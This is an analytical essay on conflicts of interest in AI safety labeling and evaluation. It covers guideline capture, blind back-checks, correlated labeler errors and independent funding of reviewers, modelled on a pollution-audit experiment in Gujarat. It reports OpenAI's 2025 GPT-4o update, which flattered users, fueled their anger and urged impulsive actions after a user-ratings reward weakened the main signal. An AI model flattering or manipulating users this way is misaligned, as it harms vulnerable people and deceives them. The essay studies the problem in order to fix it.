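The account relies partly on anonymous former employees and partly on documents the reporters obtained. xAI did not respond to their questions. The account shows that the metric and the new rule arrived within months of each other under the same owner. This suggests a connection, and the evidence is stronger than in the Google or Meta cases, but nobody has produced a message linking the metric to the rule.

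### When testers' doubts lost to usage data

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of a launch that went wrong. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

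Before OpenAI launched the update, its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and managers had to decide whether to hold the update back based on that alone. They launched it because of the positive signals from users, which OpenAI now says was "the wrong call".

By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The company also had no pre-launch test that would have measured sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes as a sign of a premature release. The testers had only a vague doubt to set against the product side's numbers, and most companies will go with the numbers in that situation, even when no one is acting in bad faith.

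OpenAI had already added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the ratings-based reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.14 (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5). With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.02. The labelers' judgments are the same in both cases, and only the weight someone chose to give them has changed.

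OpenAI's guidelines have since moved the other way. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents from a project in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. The documents show contractors training the chatbot to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. By then the company faced lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's sycophancy had contributed to several suicides, so it had an interest in the stricter rule too, though the rule is still probably a good one.

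### When the looser rule is better

Over-blocking hurts people, though safety staff can easily treat every loosening of the guidelines as a setback. A parent who can't get a clear answer about a child's medicine dose may guess or try a worse website. Those parents rarely write to the safety team, but the product team can see in the usage data that they rephrased the question twice and left.

There is a reasonable case for Google's April rule. Someone who has received threats from a former partner may paste them in and ask for help with a statement to the police. A model that can't repeat the threats can't help much. Translators and teachers run into the same problem. But someone could also paste in a racist leaflet and ask for a more persuasive version. A rule that depends only on who typed the words first treats these requests alike, so a better rule would also depend on what the user wants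 done with the words.

Product teams often have information that guideline writers lack, but they also have a stake in what the guidelines say. The earlier rule for setting thresholds helps separate the information from the stake. Suppose the safety team thinks that 2% of people who ask about paracetamol limits are at risk, and that missing one of them is 99 times as bad as refusing someone harmless. The threshold is then 1%, so the question should be blocked. The product team then produces a survey suggesting that the true share is 0.2%. If the survey is sound, the question should be allowed, even though the harm of missing someone at risk is weighted as heavily as before.

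Now suppose the product team has no survey, but points out that refusals lose subscriptions and persuades everyone to count a missed overdose as only 30 times as bad as a needless refusal. The threshold rises to about 3.2%, and the question again gets "allow". The label is the same as before, but this time it changed because of concern about the company's revenue. People in a meeting can easily confuse the two arguments, particularly when the same person makes both, so it helps to ask whether a proposed change is based on a new fact about users or a new view of how much their safety matters. The second kind of argument can be legitimate too, but someone who gains from the result shouldn't settle it.

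The old guideline was also not a neutral standard to protect. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between people's values. A guideline writer who replaces "dangerous medical information" with a precise definition will therefore change some labels, whichever definition they choose. If every such change counted as corruption, nobody could improve a guideline.

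### A test for guideline changes

A developer needs some way to tell an honest revision from capture, meaning a revision that people with a stake in the answer have made for their own benefit. Motives are hard to inspect, but records aren't. Before a change reaches labelers, the developer should have:

1. A written reason, dated before the change, that names the problem and the evidence for it.
2. A named person who approved it.
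3. A measurement of its effect on both wrong "blocks" and wrong "allows".
4. Sign-off from someone who has no launch date or growth target and is free to refuse.

A change that lacks one of these may still be a good change. It just isn't ready.

The reason for changing a guideline has to be specific enough that someone could show it is false. Another pharmacist can check the claim that "pharmacists judged that 80 of the last 100 refused dose questions were harmless", whereas "users find the health filter frustrating" could be used to justify almost anything. It also helps to ask whether the team would make the same change if the launch were six months away. If so, waiting a week for the measurement would do little harm.

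One person should approve each change to the guidelines, not just the document as a whole. Meta's standards had plenty of approval, but someone who signs off 200 pages has probably not weighed every example. Miceli and colleagues found that vendors' many layers of reviewers and managers made it hard to say who was responsible for a label. They propose that the records kept with a dataset include details such as who resolved discrepancies and whose product the labels serve. Vendors already have a reason to keep such records. The Argentine vendor in *The Data-Production Dispositif* logged the changes clients asked for as "insurance" in case a client later complained about the work. An auditor should ask for this kind of log early.

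Measuring the effect takes the most work. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 past health questions, and outside pharmacists decide that 50 of them should be refused. The pharmacists should judge by the rule's purpose, which is to prevent help with overdoses while still serving people who need dosing advice. If they judged by the new guideline instead, any label that followed it would count as correct. The developer then randomly assigns labelers to the old or new version, without telling them which one the product team prefers.

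| | Wrong "blocks" (of 950 harmless) | Wrong "allows" (of 50 dangerous) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old guideline | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| New guideline | 19 | 15 | 34 |

A product manager could truthfully report that the new guideline cuts errors by two-thirds, but it also lets through three times as many dangerous requests. The change prevents 76 wrong "blocks" and adds 10 wrong "allows", so it is worth making only if a wrong "allow" is less than 7.6 times as bad as a wrong "block". The approver should write down that ratio before seeing the table, because it is easy to settle on a convenient number afterwards. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only 50 dangerous questions, and a real test should deliberately include more.

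Labelers may apply a guideline change more broadly than its writers intended. Oesterling and colleagues' method could help detect this without asking labelers to explain themselves. It identifies which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text. It then fits a simple model to one labeler's past labels to show which concepts make that person more likely to label a text "unsafe". A developer could fit the model before and after a revision. If a new rule exempts only quoted slurs, but labelers also start labeling threats as safe, they have probably taken the rule as a hint to be more lenient overall.

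The models predicted labels with more than 80% accuracy, but that figure comes from AI labelers, and people may be less predictable. The concepts also record what a text mentions, so to study a rule like Google's, the developer would have to add a concept for whether the user or the model mentioned something first.

The final sign-off matters most when the evidence is lopsided. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, it had measured whether users liked it but not whether it flattered them. The company has since promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. That would have given the testers' doubts more weight. But OpenAI doesn't specify who will make the decision, and vague doubts will probably still be overruled if that person also has to meet the launch date.

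Some guideline changes are urgent, such as when a new slang term for a drug appears or a filter suddenly starts refusing every question about fever. The approver can then act alone, but the old rule returns after two weeks unless the change has passed the full test. Each label should include the guideline version used to produce it. Otherwise the developer may train a filter on a mixture of old and new labels and end up with a rule between the two that nobody approved.

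The developer should also keep the pharmacists' set of questions, hide it from the product team and apply every later version of the guideline to it. If ten revisions in a row each let through one more dangerous request in every hundred, the share that gets through would rise from 10% to 20%, even though each increase would be hard to detect and easy to defend. Comparing each version with last year's would reveal the rise, which would be missed if each were compared only with the one before.

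## Testing whether labels have been bent

Comparing versions of a guideline shows the effect of a new rule, but labelers can also be biased under a rule that hasn't changed. High agreement among labelers doesn't rule this out, because people with the same bias agree with each other.

### Why agreement proves little

Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Keyword*, rechecked labels on which two people had agreed. Two native speakers had independently sorted 1,000 Arabic posts containing the word for anxiety into six categories, such as personal distress and political worry. They chose the same category for 511 posts. Two of the researchers then reviewed those 511 labels under the same guidelines and changed 120 of them (23.5%). Nearly half of the changes involved one mistake both labelers had made about news reports, on which the guidelines overlapped.

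Nobody gained from that mistake, and the posts weren't safety data. The reviewers had also seen the original labels, which may have influenced them. Another person who labeled 200 of the posts without seeing anyone else's answers matched the reviewers' final labels only 60.5% of the time.

A whole group can also change its judgments without agreeing any less, so a manager who watched only for disagreement would miss the change. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), some people completed an extra step before labeling that prompted them to draw on their own experience. On one set of items, the average harm rating was 3.33 with this step and 2.53 without it, while the spread of ratings was about the same. Each set contained only six to ten items, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

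Adding a reviewer may not help either, if the reviewer only approves or rejects the existing label. Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. Reviewers approve right labels 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, so each independent approval triples the odds. Two approvals raise them to 36 to 1, a 97% chance of being right. Now suppose the reviewers want the launch as much as the labeler does, and approve 90% of wrong labels too. An approval is then no evidence that the label is right, and the chance stays at 80% however many reviewers approve it.

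Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a quality-control system can become almost certain of a wrong label in this way if it assumes that reviewers are independent. They also work out when a new label, rather than another verdict on the old one, can resolve the doubt.

### What extra labels are worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information is left when errors overlap. If *n* labelers make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their labels are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

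*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0 every label counts in full, and at ρ = 1 any number of labels counts as one. At ρ = 0.3, five labels count as about 2.3 independent labels, and twenty count as about 3. Hiring more people soon adds little, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 in this case.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has directly measured this correlation among the people who compare chatbot answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated that ten human labels on language-reasoning questions were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.16. Kohli simulated the ten labels from the pooled answers of 100 people per question, so the estimate isn't based on following actual individuals. Labelers who share a vendor, a team lead and a set of reference items could easily have a higher correlation.

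A developer can calculate ρ for its own team by comparing each person's labels with trusted answers and checking whether people make errors on the same items. The trusted answers have to come from outside the team, because if the team's majority supplies them, the errors that most people share will count as correct.

Shared bias is a problem in addition to correlation. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains that averaging does not reduce the error that all judges share. Suppose labelers rate severity from 0 to 100, and launch pressure lowers everyone's ratings by 5 points. Each person also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. Averaging 900 ratings cuts the random error to half a point (15/√900), but the average is still 5 points too low.

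Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. Suppose each labeler gets 60% of dose questions wrong because they have all heard that the client dislikes refusals. A majority vote among three labelers is then wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that, with enough voters, the majority gets wrong every item that a typical voter is more likely to get wrong than right.

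### Five tests

An auditor can find a shared bias only by comparing the labels with judgments made under different conditions. The first test below requires the least change to daily work.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Blind back-check | How often labels differ from the judgments of people with no stake, and in which direction | Why they differ |
| Hiding the product, client and launch date | Whether knowing these things was changing the labels | Bias from the guideline, the pay or the reference items |
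| Randomly telling labelers different things about who benefits | Whether the stake itself changes judgments | How large the effect is when real jobs depend on it |
| Relabeling old items under the old and new guidelines | How much of a change came from the rule and how much from the people | Which guideline is better |
| Looking for scores just on the permitted side of a cut-off | Whether people probably adjusted scores to get a verdict | Which scores they adjusted |

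### Running a blind back-check

A back-check is a second, unannounced judgment of the same item by someone with no stake in the first. Duflo and colleagues used back-checks to test pollution auditors in Gujarat, and forensic laboratories use a similar method.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes blind verification at the Houston Forensic Science Center. A second firearms examiner verifying a colleague's work can normally see the colleague's notes and conclusions. In a blind verification, the laboratory hides both, and the two examiners compare results only after a manager has recorded them.

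The laboratory also sends its analysts disguised test cases, which work like reference items. A quality division separate from the analysts' sections prepares them, using invented suspects, real street addresses and police packaging. Between 2015 and 2018 it submitted 973. Analysts completed 901 and recognized only 51 as tests.

Tests are worth disguising because people may work differently when they know they are being tested, as *Blind testing in firearms* notes. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories missed more matches and reported more false ones on disguised samples than on announced ones. A test text is easier to disguise than a test bullet, since the developer only has to put it in the ordinary queue.

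The auditor should draw most of the sample from doubtful items, such as those the filter scores close to its threshold, because Markov and colleagues found that random samples catch few mistakes when violations are rare. Some items should still come from everything that labelers marked "safe", because a filter trained on bent labels may give low scores to the same items that labelers missed.

The back-checkers should answer the same question as the labelers, under the same version of the guideline. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label the same object differently when asked about a fact and when asked whether it breaks a rule. If labelers decide whether an answer breaks the self-harm rule and back-checkers decide whether it contains a dose, their labels will differ even if nobody is biased.

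### A worked back-check

Suppose a developer randomly divides its labelers into two groups and gives both the same mix of doubtful health questions. One group hears about the launch date and the product team's complaints, and the other doesn't. A week later, outside pharmacists recheck 400 items from each group without knowing which group labeled them.

The pharmacists find that the group under launch pressure wrongly marked 48 items safe, or 12%, and the other group wrongly marked 20, or 5%. The difference is 7 percentage points, and its standard error is

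√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.0196, or about 2 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 3 to 11 points. The pressure very probably had an effect, but the developer can't yet tell whether it was modest or large.

The test should also compare how many wrong "blocks" each group made. If the pressured group made more of these too, its members were probably rushing. If it made fewer, they were leaning towards "allow". The pharmacists will also make mistakes, but they don't know which group they are checking, so their random mistakes will tend to hide a real difference and won't create a false one.

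This calculation treats the 400 items as independent. If 20 labelers each supplied 20 items, and errors by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the formula for overlapping errors makes the 400 items equivalent to about 205 independent ones. The interval then widens to roughly 2 to 12 points. With 40 labelers supplying 10 items each, the 400 items would be equivalent to about 276 independent ones, so recruiting more labelers helps more than giving each one more items.

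Ignoring the overlap between votes can change a conclusion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges compare pairs of answers. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons, a test that counted every vote as independent found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

The developer should settle the sample size before starting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates *p* and *q*, each group needs about

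7.85 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)²

independent items. Detecting 12% against 5% takes about 245 per group, but detecting 8.5% against 5% takes about 800. A small back-check that finds nothing has therefore ruled out only a large bias.

### Hiding the client

The developer can test whether knowing the product, client and launch date affects labels by hiding these details from a randomly chosen half of its labelers and comparing the two halves' labels. This requires removing product names from the guideline and the items, and keeping the client's staff out of the labelers' chat. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) reports that telling people how their labels will be used affects their judgments even when the items are identical.

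The same paper cites a survey in which more than two-thirds of crowdworkers thought that knowing a task's purpose would help them. A labeler does need to know whether a chatbot serves hospital staff or teenagers, since an answer about doses that is harmless to hospital staff could be dangerous to teenagers. The developer should give labelers that information and withhold only what reveals who gains.

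If a test hides the client's identity from half the labelers, whoever runs it should afterwards ask that half who they think the client is and what it wants. If many guess correctly, the blinding failed, and finding no difference between the two halves is only weak evidence that the labels weren't bent. Reference items can also reveal the client's preference, so outsiders should set the answers to the ones both halves use.

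### Telling labelers different things

Past records can't easily show that a stake caused a bias. As Neal explains, most studies of real court cases find that experts favor the side that hired them, but can't establish why. Lawyers may hire experts who already agree with them. Murrie and colleagues used random assignment to rule out that explanation.

A labeling team can run a smaller version of this test. All labelers get the same items and guideline, but one group is told that the client worries about needless refusals, another that it worries about missed dangers, and a third is told nothing about the client. Most developers have both worries, so both statements can be true. The organizers should explain the test afterwards and leave the results out of anyone's score.

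Otzipka and Volbert faced two problems that a labeling team might also face. They planned for at least 206 participants but got 159, partly because 78 volunteers failed questions about the necessary background knowledge. They also describe an earlier experiment in which letters from the hiring side produced no detectable loyalty. A test can find no effect either because people are impartial or because they barely noticed the sentence about the client. Otzipka and Volbert therefore asked participants to say who had hired them, and a labeling team should include a similar question.

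The team should collect reasons as well as labels, since the reasons may change before the labels do. Optional comments won't be enough. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues invited 637 people to comment on the safety of AI-generated images. A third wrote nothing, while 14% commented on more than 20 images each. Requiring a reason for a random selection of items would avoid hearing mostly from people who comment often.

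### Relabeling old items

If labels have become more lenient since spring, the guideline may have changed, the labelers may have changed, or both. To separate the two, half of today's labelers can judge a sample of spring's items using the old guideline, while the other half judge the same sample using the new one.

Suppose 30% of the stored labels for the sample are blocks, and today's labelers block 24% of the same sample under the old guideline and 15% under the new one. The difference in labelers accounts for 6 points of the drop, and the new guideline accounts for 9. A manager who compared only the 30% and 15% figures would attribute all 15 points to the guideline.

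This test works only if someone has kept the old labels. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of posts about online gender-based violence, relabeled earlier items after changing its guidelines and kept only the latest label. Relabeling makes a dataset more consistent, but discarding the old labels destroys the record an auditor would need. Storing both labels takes almost no extra work or space.

Repeated items can also reveal drift, but detecting it takes many repeats if the label is rare. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) hid 80 repeats among the phrases that each of two people marked as annoying or not. One of them marked 5.6% of the phrases from one set of papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. Yet only two of that person's repeated items changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which could easily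 happen by chance.

### Scores near a cut-off

Labelers who give severity scores and know the cut-off can change a verdict by moving a score slightly. Suppose a score of 50 or more counts as a violation in the filter's training data, and an auditor finds 130 items scored from 45 to 49 but only 70 scored from 50 to 54. If an item were equally likely to fall in either band, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in 10,000.

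A pile of scores just below 50 may have an innocent explanation. Severe items may be rarer than mild ones, so the number of items falls steadily along the whole scale. The guideline may also describe 50 as "clear danger", which few doubtful items reach. The auditor can check by giving the same items to people who don't know the cut-off, or by moving the cut-off to 60 for a week. If the pile moves to just below 60, labelers are probably choosing scores to get a particular verdict.

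### How a missed label reaches users

Suppose a training set has 10,000 items, of which 500 are harmful, and labelers miss 20% of the harmful ones. The filter then learns from 100 harmful examples marked "safe". These are only about 1% of the items marked "safe", which sounds tolerable.

The damage depends on which items are mislabeled. Suppose 1,000 of the items are dose questions that the filter cannot tell apart, and 12% of them are harmful. With accurate labels, the filter would score these questions at 12% and, with a threshold of 10%, block them all. If labelers missed a fifth of the harmful ones, it would score them all at 9.6% and allow them. The labelers would have missed 24 of the 120 harmful questions, but the filter would let through all 120 and others like them.

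A test set labeled by the same people will hide this problem. Suppose they label another 10,000 items, again with 500 harmful ones, and mark only 400 of those as harmful. The filter catches 380 of those 400 and none of the 100 they missed. The team reports that it catches 95% of harmful requests, when the true figure is 76%.

A better filter would also look worse on this test. If it caught the same 380, plus 90 of the 100 that labelers missed, it would still score 95%, but the team would count the extra 90 as false alarms, so anyone choosing between the two filters would pick the worse one. The developer therefore needs a test set labeled by people with no stake in the launch, even if it can afford only a small one.

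### Errors in public safety datasets

Published datasets contain many questionable labels. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset. The new labels matched the original "safe" or "harmful" label for only 72% of the prompts. The study selected prompts that were difficult for a classifier, so agreement should be higher across the whole dataset. The new labelers also agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so some of the mismatch is honest disagreement.

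Errors in a test set can fall mostly in one direction. *Digital Guardians* (2025) used an AI model to find suspicious labels in a test set of comments from German newspapers' readers, and three people then relabeled those comments independently. The number of comments marked as hate speech rose from 329 to 401. The three people rechecked only the comments where the model disagreed with the original label, so they would have missed any errors the model shared with the first labelers.

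A correct label can also become wrong when someone reuses it for a different question. The dataset PKU-SafeRLHF records which of two answers is safer, but both may be dangerous. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that an AI model judged 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe. A developer who treated "preferred" as "safe" would teach a chatbot to give harmful answers, even though the labelers had answered their question correctly.

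None of these studies found that a conflict of interest had caused the errors, but the people who look for errors may have a conflict of their own. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces a new safety filter and attributes a substantial share of the filter's apparent mistakes to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels in five public test sets. That may be right, but the filter's developers benefit from the conclusion. Back-checkers could test it by examining a mixture of items that the filter apparently got right and wrong, without knowing which were which.

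### When an item has no right answer

Back-checks assume that the back-checkers' labels are more accurate than the original ones. Critics can reasonably reply that contested items have no correct label. If two careful pharmacists disagree over whether a chatbot should answer "How much paracetamol is too much?", calling one of them biased just favors the other's values.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labelers have no settled view to record and make one up on the spot. They propose checking whether people's answers stay the same over time, across equivalent wordings and when the order changes. In their analysis of two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

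An auditor can test whether judgments change with the labelers' stake without knowing the correct labels. Suppose two randomly assigned groups label the same contested questions after reading a sentence about the client, which mentions needless refusals for one group and missed dangers for the other. If the first group blocks 46% of the questions and the second blocks 54%, the auditor can see that the sentence changed the labels. Detecting a difference of this size takes about 610 independent judgments per group.

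Labelers could say they took the client's worry as an instruction about which mistake to avoid, and following that instruction is arguably part of their job. To rule out this explanation, researchers can instruct everyone to treat a wrong "allow" as nine times as bad as a wrong "block", and vary only what they tell the two groups about who profits. Any remaining difference between the groups' labels is much harder to justify.

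It also helps to include a group that reads a reworded guideline with the same meaning. If the rewording also shifts the share of blocked questions by 8 points, the labels are unstable and the stake may matter no more than the phrasing. If the rewording shifts the share by only 1 point, the stake is the more likely cause of the 8-point shift.

The comparison can't show which group's judgments are closer to fair, or whether either group's are. Both groups may also share a bias from working for the same vendor under the same guideline, and changing a sentence about the client won't reveal it. To check for that bias, the developer needs judgments from people hired and paid by someone else.

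## Changing who chooses and pays the reviewers

Having someone else hire and pay reviewers costs money and slows decisions, so a developer needs a reason to think it works. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment that stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors.

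### The Gujarat experiment

A 1996 court order required many of Gujarat's more polluting plants to get a yearly audit. Each plant picked an auditor, negotiated a price and paid it. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. To discourage cheating, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

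Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but plants paid about 24,000 on average. Many auditors were presumably skipping measurements, which would have let them undercut honest competitors and still give plants the figures they wanted.

The study covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to have these audits. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

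1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checkers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

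Late in the second year, the back-checkers also visited some of the 240 plants still under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors that this might happen. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the back-checkers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checkers'. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

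The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Better auditors don't seem to explain the change, because firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system. Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% for the back-checkers.

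The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

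Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution much, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because of how the regulator set penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was only slightly over. Honest reports changed plants' behavior when the regulator was likely to act on them. Similarly, paying for honest labels is unlikely to make an AI product safer if the developer launches it regardless of what the labels show.

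### One package, tested together

The experiment can't show which of the four parts produced the effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and report the way they did before. If someone checks their work but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the tests.

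The evidence on two parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system when a back-checker had recently visited one of their clients, which suggests that the risk of a check matters by itself.

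The researchers tentatively estimate an extra cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, based mostly on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer. Gujarat's government was convinced enough to adopt the reforms in January 2015, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

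### Translating the package into labeling

A labeling operation could copy each part, and would also need to decide who may dismiss people.

| Job | Who did it in Gujarat's new system | Who could do it in labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the work | The researchers, at random | Someone with no launch target, who randomly sends each batch to a vendor or labeler |
| Holding the money | A central pool | A budget that the product team can't cut or withhold |
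| Back-checking | Engineering colleges that could never audit the same plants | Outside experts who may not bid for the labeling contract |
| Judging accuracy | A formula based on the back-checks | The same budget holder, using only items on which several outsiders agree |
| Dismissing people | The regulator, for false reports, but never the plant | The budget holder, with written reasons |

Random assignment stops a product manager from sending awkward questions to whichever vendor blocks least. It also makes it possible to compare vendors at no extra cost. If two vendors each get 1,000 doubtful health questions at random, and one blocks 30% while the other blocks 22%, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The back-checkers can then find out which vendor follows the guideline more closely. Random assignment doesn't remove conflicts of interest that come from ownership, such as Meta's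 stake in Scale AI, so whoever assigns the work should exclude vendors in which the developer or a rival has a stake.

The rule about engineering colleges is easy to overlook. A rival vendor would have a conflict of interest as a back-checker because it could win the contract by finding fault with the current vendor's work. It is still a tempting choice because it already has trained labelers.

A developer can check a much smaller share of the work than the 20% in Gujarat. A team of 50 labelers who handle 1,250 doubtful items a day would produce 25,000 doubtful labels in a month of 20 working days. If pharmacists rechecked a fifth of them at five minutes each, the work would take about 417 hours. At $100 an hour, it would cost nearly $42,000, over a third of the labelers' wages at $15 an hour. Rechecking 400 labels would cost about $3,300 and still cover eight from each labeler, so everyone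 could expect a check every month.

Deciding who should control the reviewers' budget is harder. In Gujarat, a regulator needed the auditor's report on the plant. In labeling, the developer both sells the product and uses the labels, and usually no regulator needs them. The company could keep the budget, perhaps under a board committee, which would be quick to arrange but would leave the chief executive able to interfere. An outside fund would be harder to overrule, but several developers would have to agree to pay into it or be required to by law.

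### What the pollution analogy misses

The back-checkers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. Pollution varies from day to day, but each sample has a true concentration, whereas experts can honestly disagree about a safety label.

Long preparation reduces such disagreement but doesn't end it. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) developed detailed written standards for judging AI answers about the news and had experts apply them. The experts' agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study did not cover safety labels, and the paper promotes the method of Forum AI, where its authors work.

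Goldfarb and colleagues call deep disagreement among experts "reasonable pluralism" and ask a larger group to decide, by majority vote if necessary. This gives the developer a usable label, but it doesn't make everyone who disagrees with that label dishonest. If four out of seven pharmacists would block a question, a labeler who allows it agrees with the other three, which is not comparable to inventing a pollution reading.

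Accuracy pay is therefore the part of the package that carries over least well, though its formula may still be useful. The formula averaged the gaps between the auditor's readings and the back-checker's, so a reading that was too high could offset one that was too low. Suppose a labeler and the pharmacists disagree on 20 of 100 doubtful items. If ten disagreements go each way, the labeler has no net lean. If the labeler allowed 18 items that the pharmacists would block and blocked two that they would allow, the net lean is 16 points toward "allow".

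The second pattern is more worrying, though it could reflect an honest disagreement about the rule. It should prompt a closer look before it affects anyone's pay. A labeler who picks answers at random can also have almost no net lean, so the developer still needs clear reference items to catch carelessness.

Labelers may also have different motives from pollution auditors. Many auditors in Gujarat seem to have made up readings, which they must have known were false. Labelers who favor a client may believe their own answers, like the agents in Moore and colleagues' valuation experiment, who leaned toward their own side even when paid a flat fee. Paying labelers from a central pool might therefore achieve little if their team lead still talks to the product manager every day. Random assignment and hiding the client's identity would probably matter more in labeling than in pollution audits.

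### Who should pay outside evaluators

In 2026, several groups proposed ways to make AI evaluators more independent. They focused on organizations that test models or inspect companies and said little about labeling, but the same conflicts arise when a developer hires someone to check its labels.

Kalkar and colleagues propose the scheme closest to the Gujarat design. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would choose among them and pay them. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

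Evaluators would earn their fees by reaching agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection. They would never earn more for a favorable result or for finding more failures. The administrator wouldn't need to see the findings.

Unlike in Gujarat, evaluators would bid for work by submitting plans instead of receiving it at random, and there would be no accuracy bonus. Bidding makes sense when evaluations need different skills, but it gives evaluators a reason to please the administrator. Kalkar and colleagues try to make that harmless by having reviews of past work influence future assignments. Most of the bodies in their plan don't exist yet. Two of the paper's authors organize a testing initiative that could benefit from such a fund.

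One of their precedents is Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over content decisions. Meta pays for it through a separate, irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still depends on the company for the further payments it needs to continue.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, agree that letting companies choose and pay their auditors is risky. They decline to recommend an alternative because there is little evidence on which one works, but they call for progress by the end of 2026. They give particular attention to regulators and to insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a risk.

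An insurer would be a less neutral choice to pay for safety labels. If it covered claims over missed overdoses, it would want a filter that caught them, but needless refusals would cost it almost nothing. Reviewers it paid would probably lean toward "block".

### Rules about the reviewers themselves

AEF-1, a standard from a coalition of evaluation organizations called the AI Evaluator Forum, is more modest. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 bars payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts such as financial dependence, and protects their freedom to choose methods. A developer can follow all of this and still choose and pay the evaluator, who will know that the next contract depends on the developer. The evaluators also wrote the standard for themselves.

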